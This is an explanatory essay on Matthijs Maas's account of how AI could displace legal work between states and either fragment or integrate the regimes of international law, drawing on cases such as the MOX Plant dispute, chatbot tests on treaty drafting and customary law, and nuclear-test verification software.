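# Matthijs Maas on AI, Governance Displacement and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law

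## International law, its fragmentation and Maas's account of AI disruption

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2021), in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, asked how artificial intelligence (AI) affects international law itself, rather than how international law should respond to AI. He argued that states could use AI to make, monitor and enforce their shared rules, or to control behaviour by technical means instead of rules, and that this could drive the separate bodies of international law further apart or bring them closer together. He listed ten roles that AI might play, which would not all have the same effect.

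### Law without a legislature

The world has no parliament that can pass laws binding every state, including those that object. The General Assembly of the United Nations (UN) mostly adopts recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but only on peace and security, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Most international law therefore comes from states themselves, through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that, as a rule, binds only the states that join it. A customary rule is unwritten and exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Diplomats' immunity from arrest was custom for centuries before states wrote it into a treaty in 1961. Custom can bind a state without its signature, though a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming may be exempt.

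International courts also depend on consent. Unlike a national court, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the UN's main court, can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, whether through an agreement to submit one dispute, a clause in an earlier treaty or a general declaration. Its judgments bind only the parties to the case. Parties cannot appeal to it from, say, a trade tribunal, and other international courts need not follow its rulings.

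States have built international law one subject at a time, and the rules and institutions for each subject, such as trade or human rights, form a regime. Many regimes have their own courts. Giorgetti and Pollack, in *Beyond Fragmentation*, count six standing international courts at the start of the 1990s and at least a dozen new ones by the end of that decade. Fragmentation is the division of international law into specialised regimes whose rules or courts may conflict, and defragmentation is the reduction of those conflicts. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions and agreements on one subject, with no single authority above them. New rules for AI would join many existing regimes. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas’ Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, lists human rights, trade, telecommunications and civil aviation among them.

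### The MOX Plant dispute

Britain built the MOX Plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to turn plutonium from spent nuclear fuel into "mixed oxide" fuel. Ireland feared radioactive discharges into the sea and accidents to the ships that would carry the material. In June 2001 it took Britain to arbitration under the OSPAR Convention, a treaty protecting the north-east Atlantic, to obtain passages that Britain had withheld from reports on the plant's economics. In October it began a second arbitration, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, over the pollution. Before the second panel was in place, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg to stop the plant from opening. The tribunal declined in December 2001 but ordered the two governments to cooperate and exchange information.

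Britain had argued that the dispute belonged elsewhere, since OSPAR and the European Community treaties covered much of the same ground. The Hamburg judges stated fragmentation as legal doctrine when they replied that even identical rights in different treaties exist separately, and that the same words may come to mean different things because each treaty has its own context, purpose and history.

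The OSPAR arbitrators rejected Ireland's claim in July 2003. By then the law-of-the-sea arbitrators had suspended their case because both states belonged to the European Community, whose court might have exclusive authority over the matter. The European Commission sued Ireland, and in 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken Community law by going to an outside tribunal. Ireland withdrew, and the law-of-the-sea case closed in 2008. None of the four bodies that handled the dispute over seven years decided whether the plant unlawfully polluted the Irish Sea.

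International law can reconcile treaties through systemic integration, the principle that a court reads a treaty in the light of other international rules binding its parties. Its usual legal basis is Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which requires interpreters to take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". A tribunal could, for example, use the more exact standards of a regional treaty to interpret a vague duty to protect the sea. But the principle only guides interpretation. It gives no court jurisdiction and cannot override a clear text, so it could not have settled where Ireland should sue. Lawyers also disagree about who "the parties" are. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel took the phrase to mean every member of the treaty under interpretation. For a treaty with well over a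 hundred members, that reading excludes nearly every other agreement.

### How much fragmentation matters

Giorgetti and Pollack separate the worry into two parts. The first is competition between courts. If several courts can hear a dispute, a litigant can choose the friendliest, and powerful litigants are best able to do this. The MOX Plant case shows how badly overlapping jurisdiction can go even without bad faith. The second part is inconsistent rulings. In 1986 the ICJ held that a state was responsible for irregular fighters abroad only if it had "effective control" of their operations. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later adopted a looser test, "overall control", and the ICJ then reaffirmed its own. Giorgetti and Pollack also usefully distinguish conflict, in which two courts read a rule differently at one moment, from divergence, which is more disturbing because the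 courts' readings move further apart over time.

Many lawyers think the alarm about fragmentation was overdone. James Crawford, a leading international lawyer, pointed out that international law had always been diverse and capable of fragmenting. Later scholarship found that judges borrowed from one another and managed the overlaps, and this became the standard view. The studies in *Beyond Fragmentation* support it only in some areas. Courts have converged a good deal on procedure, and those that apply the law of the sea cite one another heavily, but human rights courts do so unevenly. Judges care about the coherence of international law as a whole, but also about the independence and values of their own regime. Because the starting point differs so much between regimes, anyone making a claim about how AI will affect fragmentation needs to specify which regimes it covers.

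Some go further and defend plurality as a strength. They argue that several institutions can try different responses at once, that no single actor can easily capture them all, and that new ideas can come from the margins. Rayón-Viña attributes this position to Maas's 2025 book, which holds that plural systems adapt better to the pace of change in AI. In his newsletter post *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas makes the related point that a regime need not be one central, worldwide treaty to count as governance or to be effective.

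Plurality may well help states discover workable rules for a technology nobody yet understands, but still hurt them when a particular dispute needs one final decision. The MOX Plant case, in which a choice of four forums left Ireland without an answer, mostly illustrates the second problem and so does little to undermine the argument that plurality helps states find rules. Defragmentation is therefore not automatically an improvement, because a tool that made every regime interpret its rules the same way would settle more disputes but also end some of the experiments.

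### Three ways a technology disrupts governance

Maas uses "governance disruption" to mean the ways a technology changes the law and institutions meant to govern it. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (Liu et al., 2020), which Maas wrote with five other scholars, describes its three forms in detail, calling them "legal" development, displacement and destruction. Maas later replaced "legal" with "governance" in all three terms.

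In governance development, law remains the means of governing, but new technology exposes gaps or unclear rules that lawmakers have to fix. For example, an AI system that could track an enemy's nuclear-armed submarines might undermine deterrence in a way that no existing treaty addresses, and states might need a new one.

Governance displacement occurs when technology automates or replaces established legal practices. Here technology matters because it is useful to the people who make and apply the law. A police force that uses automatic cameras and facial recognition to find traffic offenders still enforces the old traffic code, but machines do much of the officers' work. Maas's paper describes three pathways for displacement between states: rule-making and arbitration, monitoring and enforcement, and the replacement of legal rules with technical control.

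In governance destruction, technology contributes to the erosion or decline of a body of law. Liu and colleagues give the example of cyberweapons. Victims struggle to prove who attacked them, inspectors would struggle to verify a ban, and political deadlock has blocked a global treaty that many people want. The law erodes without anyone intending it, because it does not develop as needed and the public notices. Rayón-Viña's account of the book also includes deliberate destruction, in which someone uses AI as an "anti-law weapon", for example to exploit the weaknesses of multilateral institutions.

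A single technology can have all three kinds of effect at once. In an example from the 2020 article, drones require new rules on privacy and no-fly zones, give the police a new means of surveillance, and help gangs smuggle drugs. The three forms therefore classify effects, and a technology cannot be permanently assigned to one of them. Liu and colleagues admit that the scheme does not identify the conditions that make one outcome more likely than another, so it cannot yet predict whether AI will repair or erode a given treaty.

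### A hard case: translated evidence

If an international criminal court received forty thousand intercepted messages in a language none of its judges could read, and had an AI system translate them, would the court undergo displacement?

Read literally, the definition is too broad. It covers machine translation of evidence, because translating evidence is an established practice of such courts and software has automated it, but it would also cover word processors replacing typing pools, and all other office equipment. The 2020 article gives a narrower account, in which displacement lets regulators reach their results with less reliance on the traditional machinery of the law, and its automated form concerns the production, adjudication and enforcement of legal rules. A translation is an input to adjudication. If the parties can contest it and a human interpreter resolves their disagreements,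 the judges decide the case much as they did before, and "assistance" describes the change better than "displacement".

Suppose that one message contains an order to "clear" a village, and that the original verb could mean evacuating the inhabitants or killing them. Choosing between the two comes close to a finding about criminal intent. If the judges adopt the software's choice because nobody has time to review forty thousand messages, the software has done part of the adjudication, and displacement has begun. The only difference between the two versions of this example is the amount of human review. Even the second version is a mild case, because Liu and colleagues class all legal automation as an incomplete, "soft" form of displacement that leaves the legal rules in force.

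The same court might also face governance development. Defence lawyers would challenge the translations, and the judges would need rules for admitting them. The 2020 article notes that wiretaps, fingerprints and DNA tests also changed how legal systems gathered proof and then forced them to write new law about it.

### From the thesis to the book

Maas submitted his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, to the University of Copenhagen in September 2020, the same month his article with Liu appeared. The paper on fragmentation is dated 17 March 2021. He defended the thesis online on 21 April, according to Uniavisen's notice *Online PhD defence*. Oxford University Press published the book developed from the thesis, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, in the autumn of 2025.

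The thesis analyses AI through several "lenses", two of which are relevant here. Chapter 5 covers governance disruption, with a history of technologies that disrupted, automated or augmented international law and a taxonomy of their effects. Chapter 6 covers regime complexity separately. It takes the fragmented order as given and treats AI as the thing to be governed. It discusses which instruments can still work for AI when global governance is itself changing, and whether states should expect comprehensive treaties or scattered informal institutions.

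The 2021 paper applies the disruption framework, concentrating on displacement, and reverses the question of chapter 6 by examining how automation could change the structure of international law. Maas and Liu had already linked the two subjects in their article, where they warned that separate fields of law may each adapt to AI without coordination and so make the law as a whole less coherent. That warning concerned development and covered only the loss of coherence. Focusing on displacement allows Maas to ask also whether AI might restore it.

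Maas had already used the three-part scheme in *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), where he thought an automated international law unlikely. The 2021 paper examines that possibility in detail and adds the effect of automation on relations between regimes, which the 2019 scheme left out.

The book keeps disruption and regime complexity in separate chapters, again the fifth and sixth, according to the table of contents listed by the bookseller Jongbloed. Rayón-Viña finds the disruption chapter's diagnosis clear, but thinks the chapter explains too little about who gains and who loses from each reform, or why those who profit from opacity would accept restraint. This objection applies especially to fragmentation, because a state that benefits from choosing its forum has little reason to fund or trust a machine that makes the forums agree.

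## Governance displacement: three ways AI could take over legal work between states

Diplomats draft treaties, inspectors look for breaches, arbitrators settle disputes, and officials and commanders decide whether to obey. Maas's three pathways would each hand some of this work to machines. Automated rule-making, arbitration, monitoring and enforcement would keep legal rules but change who handles them. Architectural control would build limits into technology and might replace legal rules altogether. The pathways also need very different amounts of consent. A foreign ministry can adopt a drafting tool on its own, but a machine with authority over two states needs both to accept it.

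### Drafting treaties and deciding disputes

A treaty usually starts as a draft by one government's lawyers, which states then negotiate before each decides whether to sign and ratify it. A state can have AI write this first draft without anyone else's permission, because it may prepare its proposals however it likes. Two states could in principle appoint software to arbitrate a dispute between them, but both would have to agree. Under the ICJ's Statute, judges must be "persons of high moral character", so appointing an AI judge there would require an amendment ratified by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

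In 2025 the American law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested large language models on international legal work. They asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to draft treaties, and ChatGPT and Meta AI to identify customary law, then judged the answers against their own expertise.

For the drafting test, the professors chose two politically awkward subjects. One treaty would keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, on terms that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council could sign. The other would govern extradition between the United States and China, which have no extradition treaty. ChatGPT produced a first draft in about fifteen seconds, while the professors thought they would have needed several days. Its nuclear text banned automated launch decisions, let AI advise human decision-makers within limits, separated early-warning systems from launch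 systems, and provided for inspections and annual reports. When the professors asked how an American diplomat might persuade China to join, ChatGPT gave eight arguments, which they found credible. Its extradition draft allowed a state to refuse to hand over people who might face execution or persecution. Both clauses are unusual in American treaties, but the professors thought them sensible in a treaty with China.

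They were judging as American lawyers, however, and China may refuse to discuss a text that suits the United States. Recent history also suggests that drafting a treaty on the nuclear question, which ChatGPT did in seconds, was never the main obstacle. President Biden reportedly raised the question with President Xi in 2023, and China would not commit itself. It took another year for the two leaders to agree on a sentence, in a non-binding political statement, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fast drafting may matter more to a small foreign ministry that has few treaty lawyers and would otherwise negotiate from another state's text.

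Customary law was a harder test because the evidence for it is scattered across the conduct and statements of many governments. The chatbots answered the well-known questions correctly, saying that custom forbids torture, does not forbid the death penalty, and does not allow a territorial sea of fifteen nautical miles. ChatGPT also found Nigeria's Anti-Torture Act of 2017, which a lawyer unfamiliar with the country might have missed. It did worse on narrower questions. Asked about a state's responsibility for armed groups it controls, it correctly reported the rival tests of "effective control" and "overall control", then listed ten countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America as supporters of the basic rule. Its only source for all ten was a report about violence against gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa, which mentioned effective control once and contained no evidence of those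 governments' legal views. Meta AI invented an ICJ opinion on the death penalty.

The study is small. Two experts wrote the questions and graded the answers, without a fixed scoring scheme or human lawyers doing the same tasks for comparison, and they call it a first effort that establishes nothing definitive. The version of ChatGPT they tested had training data ending in July 2024, and they judged it to be at best as good as a junior associate or student research assistant. Models in late 2026 are much more capable, so we can't infer much about their error rate from this one. The pattern of errors may still hold, though. ChatGPT answered well on questions that lawyers often write about and poorly on questions that only a government's own statements could settle. A better model can search those statements only if the government has published them.

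Machine arbitration has gone furthest in private commerce. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. It drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. No two governments have publicly agreed to anything comparable. In his newsletter, criticalmaas, Maas half-jokingly suggested automating only the parts of international law that are entirely uncontested. Taken literally, that would exclude arbitration, which exists because the parties disagree, but allow minor tasks such as calculating the interest on an award after the tribunal has fixed the rate.

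### Detecting breaches and responding to them

Treaty monitors already use machine learning to look for nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not yet in force, but the organisation preparing for it in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations that record seismic waves, sound and radioactive particles. Software has to work out which of thousands of signals came from the same event. Since 2018 NET-VISA, a program that grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, has helped the organisation's analysts. It combines statistical models of where seismic events occur, how waves travel through the earth and how often each station misses a signal, and searches for the set of events that best explains the recordings. In early trials it found events that human analysts had overlooked.

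Automation changes the human work of sifting signals here. Analysts still review the results, and the treaty leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will need votes from at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council. States could accept automated processing fairly easily on these terms, since they all have access to the same data and none is bound by the computer's output.

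Biological weapons are a much harder case. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans their development, production and stockpiling, but it has no independent inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Governments negotiated a verification system for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspections might expose defence and commercial secrets. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust.

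More than a year later, the convention has no such system. Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, describes discussions that the UN's disarmament research institute convened on how science could strengthen the treaty, from scientific advice to practical tools. In December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a working group of the convention's members that the convention provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also mentioned the lack of a permanent body to assess new science. Any AI verification system would presumably need such a body to decide what the system should look for.

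Part of the difficulty is that when violations are rare, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. A nuclear explosion has a distinctive physical signature, but the equipment that grows a pathogen for a weapon can also grow one for a vaccine. Suppose a system screened 10,000 laboratories, five of which were breaking the ban, and it caught 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flagged one per cent of the rest. It would flag about 100 innocent laboratories and four or five guilty ones. More than 95 per cent of the alarms would be false, and people would have to visit the sites to find out which. Such a system could help inspectors choose where to go, but it could not replace them, and states have not agreed to inspections.

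Secrecy adds a political difficulty. *Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 article by Maas and Olasunkanmi, treats intrusive monitoring as a major obstacle to new agreements on advanced AI, because the checks that reassure other states can also reveal sensitive information. A machine might ease this tradeoff if it examined the data inside a facility and released only a verdict. But the other states would have to trust that the host had not tampered with the machine or fed it corrupted data. Maas's newsletter lists both secrecy and this kind of "data poisoning" as reasons not to automate.

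Enforcement is further from automation than detection. An injured state's usual remedy is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to push the wrongdoer back into compliance, such as suspending a treaty benefit. Before acting, the injured state must normally call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate. Software that suspended the benefit as soon as it detected a breach would skip these steps, so both states would have to accept the arrangement beforehand, including the risk of punishment for a false alarm. Despite his doubts about automated law, Maas thought in *International Law Does Not Compute* that AI might help enforce compliance. The nuclear-test case supports him on detection, but there is no comparable case of an automated response.

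### Building the limit into the machine

Architectural control means steering behaviour by building limits into technology instead of issuing rules that people may obey or break. For example, a driver can ignore a speed limit but cannot exceed 90 kilometres an hour in a lorry built to go no faster. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the idea in 1999, arguing that architecture regulates behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms.

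Suppose that two states dispute a strip of sea and agree to keep their patrol ships out of it. Under a treaty rule, a captain caught in a storm can still shelter there, and the captain's state can plead distress, which excuses a breach when there was no other reasonable way to save the lives in the captain's care. But if the ships' navigation systems prevent them from entering the area, the captain has to stay in the storm. Engineers could add an exception for bad weather, but the software would need a way to measure how bad the weather was, and a captain who wanted to enter for other reasons could falsify the readings.

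A state preserves its claim by objecting to intrusions, and a long silence can count as acceptance. If no ship ever crosses the boundary set in the software, neither government has an occasion to object, and that boundary could become the legal border without either having conceded it. Careful drafters would state in the treaty that the boundary does not affect either state's claim, but that clause is a legal rule that the technology has not replaced.

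States have also changed international law by overstepping it. In 1947 Peru claimed 200 nautical miles of sea, when many governments recognised only three. Other states protested, and Peru later seized American tuna boats that ignored the claim. Yet the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave every coastal state control over fishing and other resources out to 200 miles. If Peru's patrol boats had been physically unable to act beyond the old limit, Peru could still have argued for a new one, but without the practice that gave its argument force.

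This objection has less weight where nobody has a good reason to break the rule. American nuclear weapons have coded locks that prevent anyone from arming them without authorisation, and few people would think international law is worse off because a rogue officer cannot disobey. Architectural control is easiest to defend for prohibitions like this, and hardest where the rule is vague, disputed or likely to need changing.

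It also rarely makes disobedience impossible, because someone controls the technology. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, long used software to keep its drones out of restricted areas, such as those around airports. In 2017 it extended the block to much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using small drones as weapons. No treaty required this, and some owners bought modified software that removed the limits. In January 2025 DJI replaced the block in the United States with a warning that the operator can dismiss, which let pilots break the American flight restrictions again, although these stayed in force.

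A state that builds its own ships or drones can remove a limit by changing the software, as DJI can with its drones. The choice to disobey then moves from the captain to the government. Other states would want a treaty against such changes and a way to check for them, which brings back both legal rules and the problem of intrusive monitoring. Where foreign companies supply the machines, the consent of those companies and of the governments that regulate them also matters. Architectural control could thus shift power from the states that negotiate a rule to those that manufacture the equipment.

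Maas now proposes AI agents that refuse instructions which would breach a designated treaty, so a legal text would still set the limit. This remains a proposal, and the nearest product that *Treaty-Following AI* mentions is Defense Llama, a military model that Scale AI markets as trained on data that include the norms of the laws of war. Such training only makes some outputs less likely, which is a much weaker limit than a lock that makes a ship unable to cross a line.

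### The premises behind displacement

The general argument for displacement can be reconstructed as three premises: AI can do the legal task well enough, states have reason to adopt it, and adopting it changes the legal process itself, not just its speed.

Whether AI does legal work "well enough" is hard to establish when nobody knows the right answer. Diplomats often deliberately leave a treaty term vague because they could not agree on anything clearer, and no later event will show which reading was correct. If a model agreed with past judges every time, that would show only that it could imitate them. One reply is that many legal tasks have checkable answers, such as whether a cited document contains the claim, or whether two stations recorded the same explosion. For the rest, human arbitrators cannot prove that they are right either. Their awards bind because the parties agreed beforehand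 to accept them. On this view the premise holds, but the machine's authority depends on consent, which capability alone will not produce.

States' reasons to adopt AI are also mixed. Maas argued in 2019 that the strategic capabilities AI offers would weaken powerful states' reasons to take part in international regimes or comply with them. A state that can get its way without the law has little use for better legal tools. But in *‘Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change’ (PhD dissertation)*, Maas expects states to use AI to contest treaty regimes as well as to support them, and a government needs legal research as much to attack a treaty as to defend it. Underfunded institutions have a simpler reason, which is to save time. Deeks and Hollis point out that Google's NotebookLM could summarise the submissions for a UN review of a country's human rights record within ten minutes, while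 human coders can take weeks or months. All this supports the premise for research, drafting and sorting evidence, but it gives a powerful state hardly any reason to let AI make decisions that bind it.

Faster legal work sometimes changes little, as when a ministry gets a first draft in seconds and then spends a year negotiating it. But it could also change the law, because the amount of work required has shaped the law. Courts and scholars have often inferred custom from the conduct of a few states, partly because studying nearly two hundred was impractical. If software made a full survey practical, a judgment that relied on six governments would be easier to challenge, and states that courts used to ignore could count for more. The tools could also have the opposite effect. Meta AI's answers in the 2025 tests often centred on the United States, whose practice is already among the easiest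 to find, and a lawyer who trusted them would have given that practice still more weight.

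## How AI could divide or join the regimes of international law

Software that changes how lawyers draft treaties, identify custom or look for breaches may also change how well the regimes of international law fit together. Maas lists ten roles AI could play in this process. AI is a problem for the law in some roles, a legal tool in others, and a force acting on the whole legal order in the rest. This division roughly follows his three forms of governance disruption. His abstract gives most of the roles only a short metaphorical name, so any fuller definition is partly a reconstruction. The examples that follow are not his.

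### The ten roles

AI can cause trouble for existing law even if no lawyer uses it. It is a "canary in the coal mine" that highlights the need for more harmony between regimes. When a border agency uses AI to screen asylum seekers, for example, treaties on refugees, human rights and data protection may all apply, and may differ on whether an applicant can insist on a human decision. This inconsistency existed before AI, but the use of AI gives governments a reason to deal with it.

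A "tough knot" is presumably a problem that several regimes already struggle to solve together and that AI makes harder. For example, the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters, while human rights treaties forbid arbitrary killing. Lawyers have argued for decades about how the two apply together in wartime. A weapon that selects its own targets adds the question of whether killing by machine is always arbitrary.

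As a "generator of regime fault lines", AI would create conflicts between regimes that previously had little to do with each other. For example, the CPTPP, a trade agreement mostly among Pacific countries, protects trade secrets by generally forbidding its members to demand a foreign company's source code as a condition for selling mass-market software. This clause can conflict with safety rules now that governments want to inspect AI systems for dangers. If the conflict led governments to harmonise the two sets of rules, AI would also have served as a canary, so these roles depend partly on how states respond.

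Maas thinks that even modest legal automation could let AI play four roles: a shield against fragmentation, a patch for it, a cure for it or an accelerator of it. The names suggest that a shield prevents new conflicts between regimes, a patch repairs a particular conflict, and a cure removes whatever keeps causing them. An accelerator makes conflicts more frequent or brings them on sooner.

The remaining roles could help erode the legal order or encourage states to contest it. As a "differential enabler", AI helps some actors more than others. This can happen through legal automation, as when one ministry has better treaty software than its opponent, or through other uses of AI, as when one navy has better drones.

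A "driver of value shifts" changes what people want from the law. *International Law Does Not Compute* had already separated the direct legal effects of technology, such as new kinds of behaviour, from indirect effects that work through incentives or values. Military software could have indirect effects. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that developers build legal interpretations and value judgments into it in peacetime. If they designed a targeting program to allow a certain number of civilian deaths, officers who used it for years might come to regard that number as normal.

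An "asymmetric weapon" presumably lets someone damage the legal order with much less effort than others need to defend it. For example, someone could send a human rights body ten thousand invented complaints, each of which takes seconds to generate and hours to check. In Rayón-Viña's account of the 2025 book, the "anti-law weapon" also includes tools for manipulating public opinion and undermining trust in elections. Those tools aren't used for legal work, so this role doesn't require legal automation either.

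### Whether shield, patch and cure are distinct

A shield and a patch differ mainly in timing. A warning that two clauses clash is a shield if negotiators receive it before they sign and a patch if a judge receives it ten years later, though the same software can produce both. The timing matters because negotiators can rewrite a draft, whereas amending a treaty in force requires its members to agree again, and a judge can only interpret it.

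A cure is harder to separate from the other two roles, because the distinction depends on why international law is fragmented. If treaties conflict because drafters overlook older texts, a shield that every drafter uses is already a cure. But if they conflict because states want different things, no number of patches will amount to a cure, since states will keep writing conflicting treaties.

Ending fragmentation might also be undesirable. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) warned that locking in an inadequate central institution could be worse than fragmentation, and argued that fragmented institutions can organise themselves. They were writing about institutions for governing AI, but using software to end the fragmentation of international law would carry a similar risk.

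### One program in four roles

In a hypothetical negotiation, forty governments are drafting a treaty on dangerous AI systems. One article requires every member to inspect the source code of a high-risk system before anyone may sell it in its territory. Several of the governments also belong to the CPTPP, a real trade agreement that limits when members can require access to source code as a condition of sale.

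A program could look for treaty conflicts by breaking each text into separate duties and recording who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. It could then search for pairs of duties in which one treaty requires what another forbids, and check whether any state is party to both treaties. Here it would match the inspection article with the CPTPP clause and list the governments that could not easily obey both.

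If the negotiators see this warning before they sign, they can instead require tests of a system's behaviour, which need no source code, and the program will have worked as a shield. If they find out only after the treaty is in force, the CPTPP's members could agree that source code inspections fall under their existing exception for measures necessary to protect human life. That would patch this conflict but not prevent the next one. A cure would require the bodies responsible for trade, AI and human rights to all use the program and, more importantly, to promise not to adopt a text until they had answered its warnings.

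An AI company that disliked the inspections could use the same program to find the trade clause, then persuade a friendly government to bring a complaint. This use of the program would accelerate fragmentation by turning an unnoticed overlap into a dispute.

Who owns the program matters because a government can benefit from a warning that no one else receives. If a UN body published every warning, all forty governments would have the same chance to fix the draft. A government that kept the program to itself could let the inspection article pass, collect whatever it had won for signing, and invoke the trade clause later. Rivals with equally good software would spot the trick, so private ownership does the most harm when only a few governments have the tool.

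The training texts affect what the program counts as a conflict. A program trained mostly on trade rulings might read the exception for protecting life narrowly and report a serious clash, while one trained on human rights rulings might find none. If each regime bought the program that agreed with its own judges, the regimes could drift further apart, and each could cite a technical finding to support its position. Training one program on all the texts wouldn't fully solve this, because its developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each court.

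Even a well-trained program may miss conflicts between norms if it compares only their wording. Yip (2024), in *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law*, argues that such conflict lies in the incompatibility people experience in a particular context, not in the wording alone. The MOX Plant case supports this. Comparing the treaties' duties to protect the sea would have shown that they largely agreed, because the dispute was over which court could apply the treaties.

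Negotiators may distrust the program even when it is accurate. Suppose it is right about the source code clause, but an American company built it and Chinese negotiators suspect that it hides conflicts that would embarrass Washington. They build their own, and the two delegations now argue about software as well as the treaty. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI generally, in which authority moves to whoever controls the institutions that check AI systems when great powers cannot credibly verify each other's. A middle power that ran a program both sides trusted might therefore gain influence over the treaty, and would have its own interests in what the program reported.

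The program is most likely to reduce conflict if every government sees the warnings before signing, accepts them as honest and wants the treaties to be compatible. Better software can help with the first two conditions but does little to make governments want compatible treaties.

### Gaps that states want

Calling AI a "patch" or a "cure" treats fragmentation as a defect that nobody intended. This is partly right. Trade ministries negotiate trade treaties and environment ministries negotiate environmental ones, often with little contact, and a small country can't send experts to every meeting. *After Fragmentation* argues that the problem is poor coordination between norms and authorities, rather than the number of collisions between them. An AI tool that finds conflicts addresses the cause to the extent that coordination fails because officials don't know about the overlaps.

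But states also divide the law on purpose. In 2007 the legal scholars Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued that powerful states favour many narrow agreements because these make it harder for weaker states to form coalitions and trade concessions across subjects. The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024 deliberately excludes national defence.

Negotiators sometimes write the conflict into the treaty itself. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 regulates trade in living genetically modified organisms. Its preamble says that the Protocol does not change its members' rights under existing treaties, but also that it is not subordinate to those treaties. Countries that exported modified crops wanted the first statement, other governments wanted the second, and the negotiators kept both. The World Trade Organization panel that read "the parties" so narrowly in 2006 was hearing a case about European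 restrictions on such crops. It declined to take the Protocol into account because the United States, one of the complainants, had not joined. The negotiators already knew that the Protocol might clash with trade law, so they would have learned nothing new from a program that predicted it.

Where states want gaps between regimes, better detection may help them find more. Suppose a program reveals a hundred inconsistencies between two regimes. Governments close the sixty that nobody wanted, and litigants begin to exploit ten of the other forty. The treaties are now more consistent, but there are ten more disputes. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) makes the related argument that the effects of overlapping institutions vary with actors' reasons for turning the overlap into open conflict. A count of inconsistencies would not measure those reasons.

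This objection weakens the claim that warnings can resolve conflicts more than the claim that they can protect weaker states. A weak state that learns about a gap before signing can demand a better clause or stay out, even if a stronger state put the gap there deliberately. A government that has seen a public warning can't plausibly claim later that the conflict surprised it. Warnings might also help distinguish accidental conflicts from deliberate ones. If all sides see the same warning and nobody will change the text, at least one of them probably prefers the conflict.

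### Who gains and who loses

Rayón-Viña complains that the 2025 book treats winners and losers only "relatively tangentially". This is a serious complaint at least for the conflict-finder, because the same program could protect a weak state or help a strong state trap a weak one.

The ten roles partly answer the complaint. A differential enabler helps some actors more than others by definition, and a weapon has a user and a target, so Maas clearly expected AI to redistribute power. By Rayón-Viña's account, the book also covers "challenger" states as well as the great powers. These states, such as the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and France, invest in their own models because they want sovereignty. Still, the term "differential enabler" doesn't identify which actors AI helps, and a government needs to know that when deciding whether to adopt a tool.

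The likely winners include more than the strongest states. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* points out that large technology firms can pay lawyers to navigate dozens of sets of rules, which start-ups often cannot afford. Cheap legal AI could narrow that gap, unless the large firms also have better models. According to Geneva Graduate Institute's *The Politics of Inevitability*, states with little capacity of their own can now choose only which bloc's approach to join. A technically capable middle power may do better, because rivals who distrust each other may need it as a go-between.

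Rayón-Viña's criticism most affects AI's role as a driver of value shifts. Values can shift without anyone planning it, but when they shift through software, somebody chose its settings. If officers come to accept a program's estimate of tolerable civilian deaths, its developers and the defence ministry that bought it have changed what a legal rule means in practice without negotiating with anyone.

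The book ends with a five-step framework for analysing AI regimes. One step tracks whether they are fragmenting or integrating, and another assesses the consequences for effectiveness and legitimacy. A regime can be effective and still favour the states that designed it, so analysts could meet the criticism fairly easily by asking whom the regime benefits when assessing those consequences. It is much harder to explain why the favoured states would agree to change it.

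### Effects visible in 2026

Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, finds that international bodies and arrangements for governing AI have multiplied rapidly and resemble a regime complex. The philosopher Luciano Floridi says this governance consists mostly of "soft law", meaning declarations, principles and other instruments that do not bind states.

This is fragmentation in the rules about AI, not fragmentation that AI tools cause. It is also mild in one respect, because a state can ignore a non-binding declaration without breaking the law. Much of the practical friction comes from differences between national laws. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes companies that operate from permissive countries and reach stricter markets through intermediaries, which they can do even when no treaties conflict. The evidence therefore gives some support to AI as a canary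 and a generator of fault lines, but little of it bears on AI as a shield, patch, cure or accelerator.

The evidence that states divide AI governance deliberately is stronger. *Digital Disintegration* describes "techno-blocs", in which governments and firms cooperate to control the inputs to AI and exclude others. They work outside multilateral institutions, through measures such as export controls on advanced chips and bans on foreign platforms. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) also blames conflicting interests. Governments that want growth resist regulation, and rivals do not trust each other to limit military uses. Better summits or clearer principles will therefore not solve the problem, and neither would a conflict-finder.

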